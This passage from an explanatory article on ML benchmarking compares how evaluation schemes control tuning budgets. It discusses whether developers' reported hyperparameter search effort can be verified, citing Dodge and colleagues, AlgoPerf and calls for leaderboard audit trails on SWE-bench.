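| Auto-Research Arena | Nine targets, such as size or delay | At most 100 experiments, all on record | New in 2026 |
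| Ludwig toolkit | Optional measurement | Same ranges and budget for every model | Software from 2021 |
| EfficientQA | Storage limit | No control | Held once, in 2020 |
| Retrieval budgets | Limit on delay or price | No control | Proposal from 2023 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Price beside the score | No control | In use |
| ARC Prize | Price beside the score | No control | In use |
| Reported trial counts | No control | The developer's word | Rare on leaderboards |

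### Can anyone check a reported tuning budget?

Disclosing tuning effort requires the least extra work of these designs, and it is the only one that developers of closed models could adopt immediately. Dodge and colleagues proposed in 2019 that researchers report the validation scores from their hyperparameter search and the search budget along with the test score. Readers could then plot the tuning curve and see how much of a model's lead depended on the last 50 trials. Conference checklists adopted the proposal, but most leaderboards have not.

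A finished system contains no record of failed attempts. Rerunning the winning configuration, as the organisers of the LLM Efficiency Challenge and Parameter Golf did, shows that the published settings produce the published score within the compute limit, but not how many attempts the developer made to find them. Even this limited check takes a lot of work. In the LLM Efficiency Challenge, more than half of the submitted software packages failed to build at first, and the organisers had to repair them.

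A log meant to record every trial can show that a developer ran at least 50, but not that there were no others. Developers also have a motive to leave trials out, because once readers discount scores for heavy tuning, the same score is more impressive with fewer trials. A report of heavy tuning is easier to trust, since few developers would gain from exaggerating how much they tuned.

Outsiders can test whether a stated tuning budget is plausible if the developer also gives the hyperparameter ranges. Suppose a developer reports that the best of ten random trials scored 92. Someone else draws 200 configurations from the same ranges, and only two of them (1%) reach 92. A ten-trial search would find one that good about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99^10). That is reason for doubt, though the developer may have been lucky. Dodge and colleagues ran this kind of check on BiDAF. But a developer who has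 already searched widely can publish narrow ranges around the winner, which makes the claim of ten trials look plausible.

Developers also have no agreed point from which to start counting, as with the Transformer settings inherited from T5, so two honest ones could report very different totals for the same work.

Some recent proposals for more openness concern the benchmark instead. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would list the problems reviewers found in the tasks, any unstated requirements in the hidden tests, and the organiser's safeguards against leaks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. His main cases are SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped recommending in February 2026, and SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks to be broken in a July 2026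 audit.

An audit trail of that kind would make some trials less useful to developers, though it would not count them, because a task with an unstated requirement favours a developer who has scored enough versions to discover it. Ganhotra would apply the same standard to the private benchmarks that companies quote in announcements, where outsiders can check neither the tasks nor the tuning.

Organisers who need a verified budget therefore have to run the search themselves, as in AlgoPerf and Auto-Research Arena, or make extra search less useful with hidden tasks or borrowed settings. Developers can make a more modest claim that others can check. In their report on the first AlgoPerf competition, Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a training algorithm include its hyperparameter ranges and a tuning procedure, ideally one that adapts to the user's budget. Another team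 can then run the procedure for ten trials on a new dataset and see what score it reaches, without having to trust the developer's account of how the settings were found.
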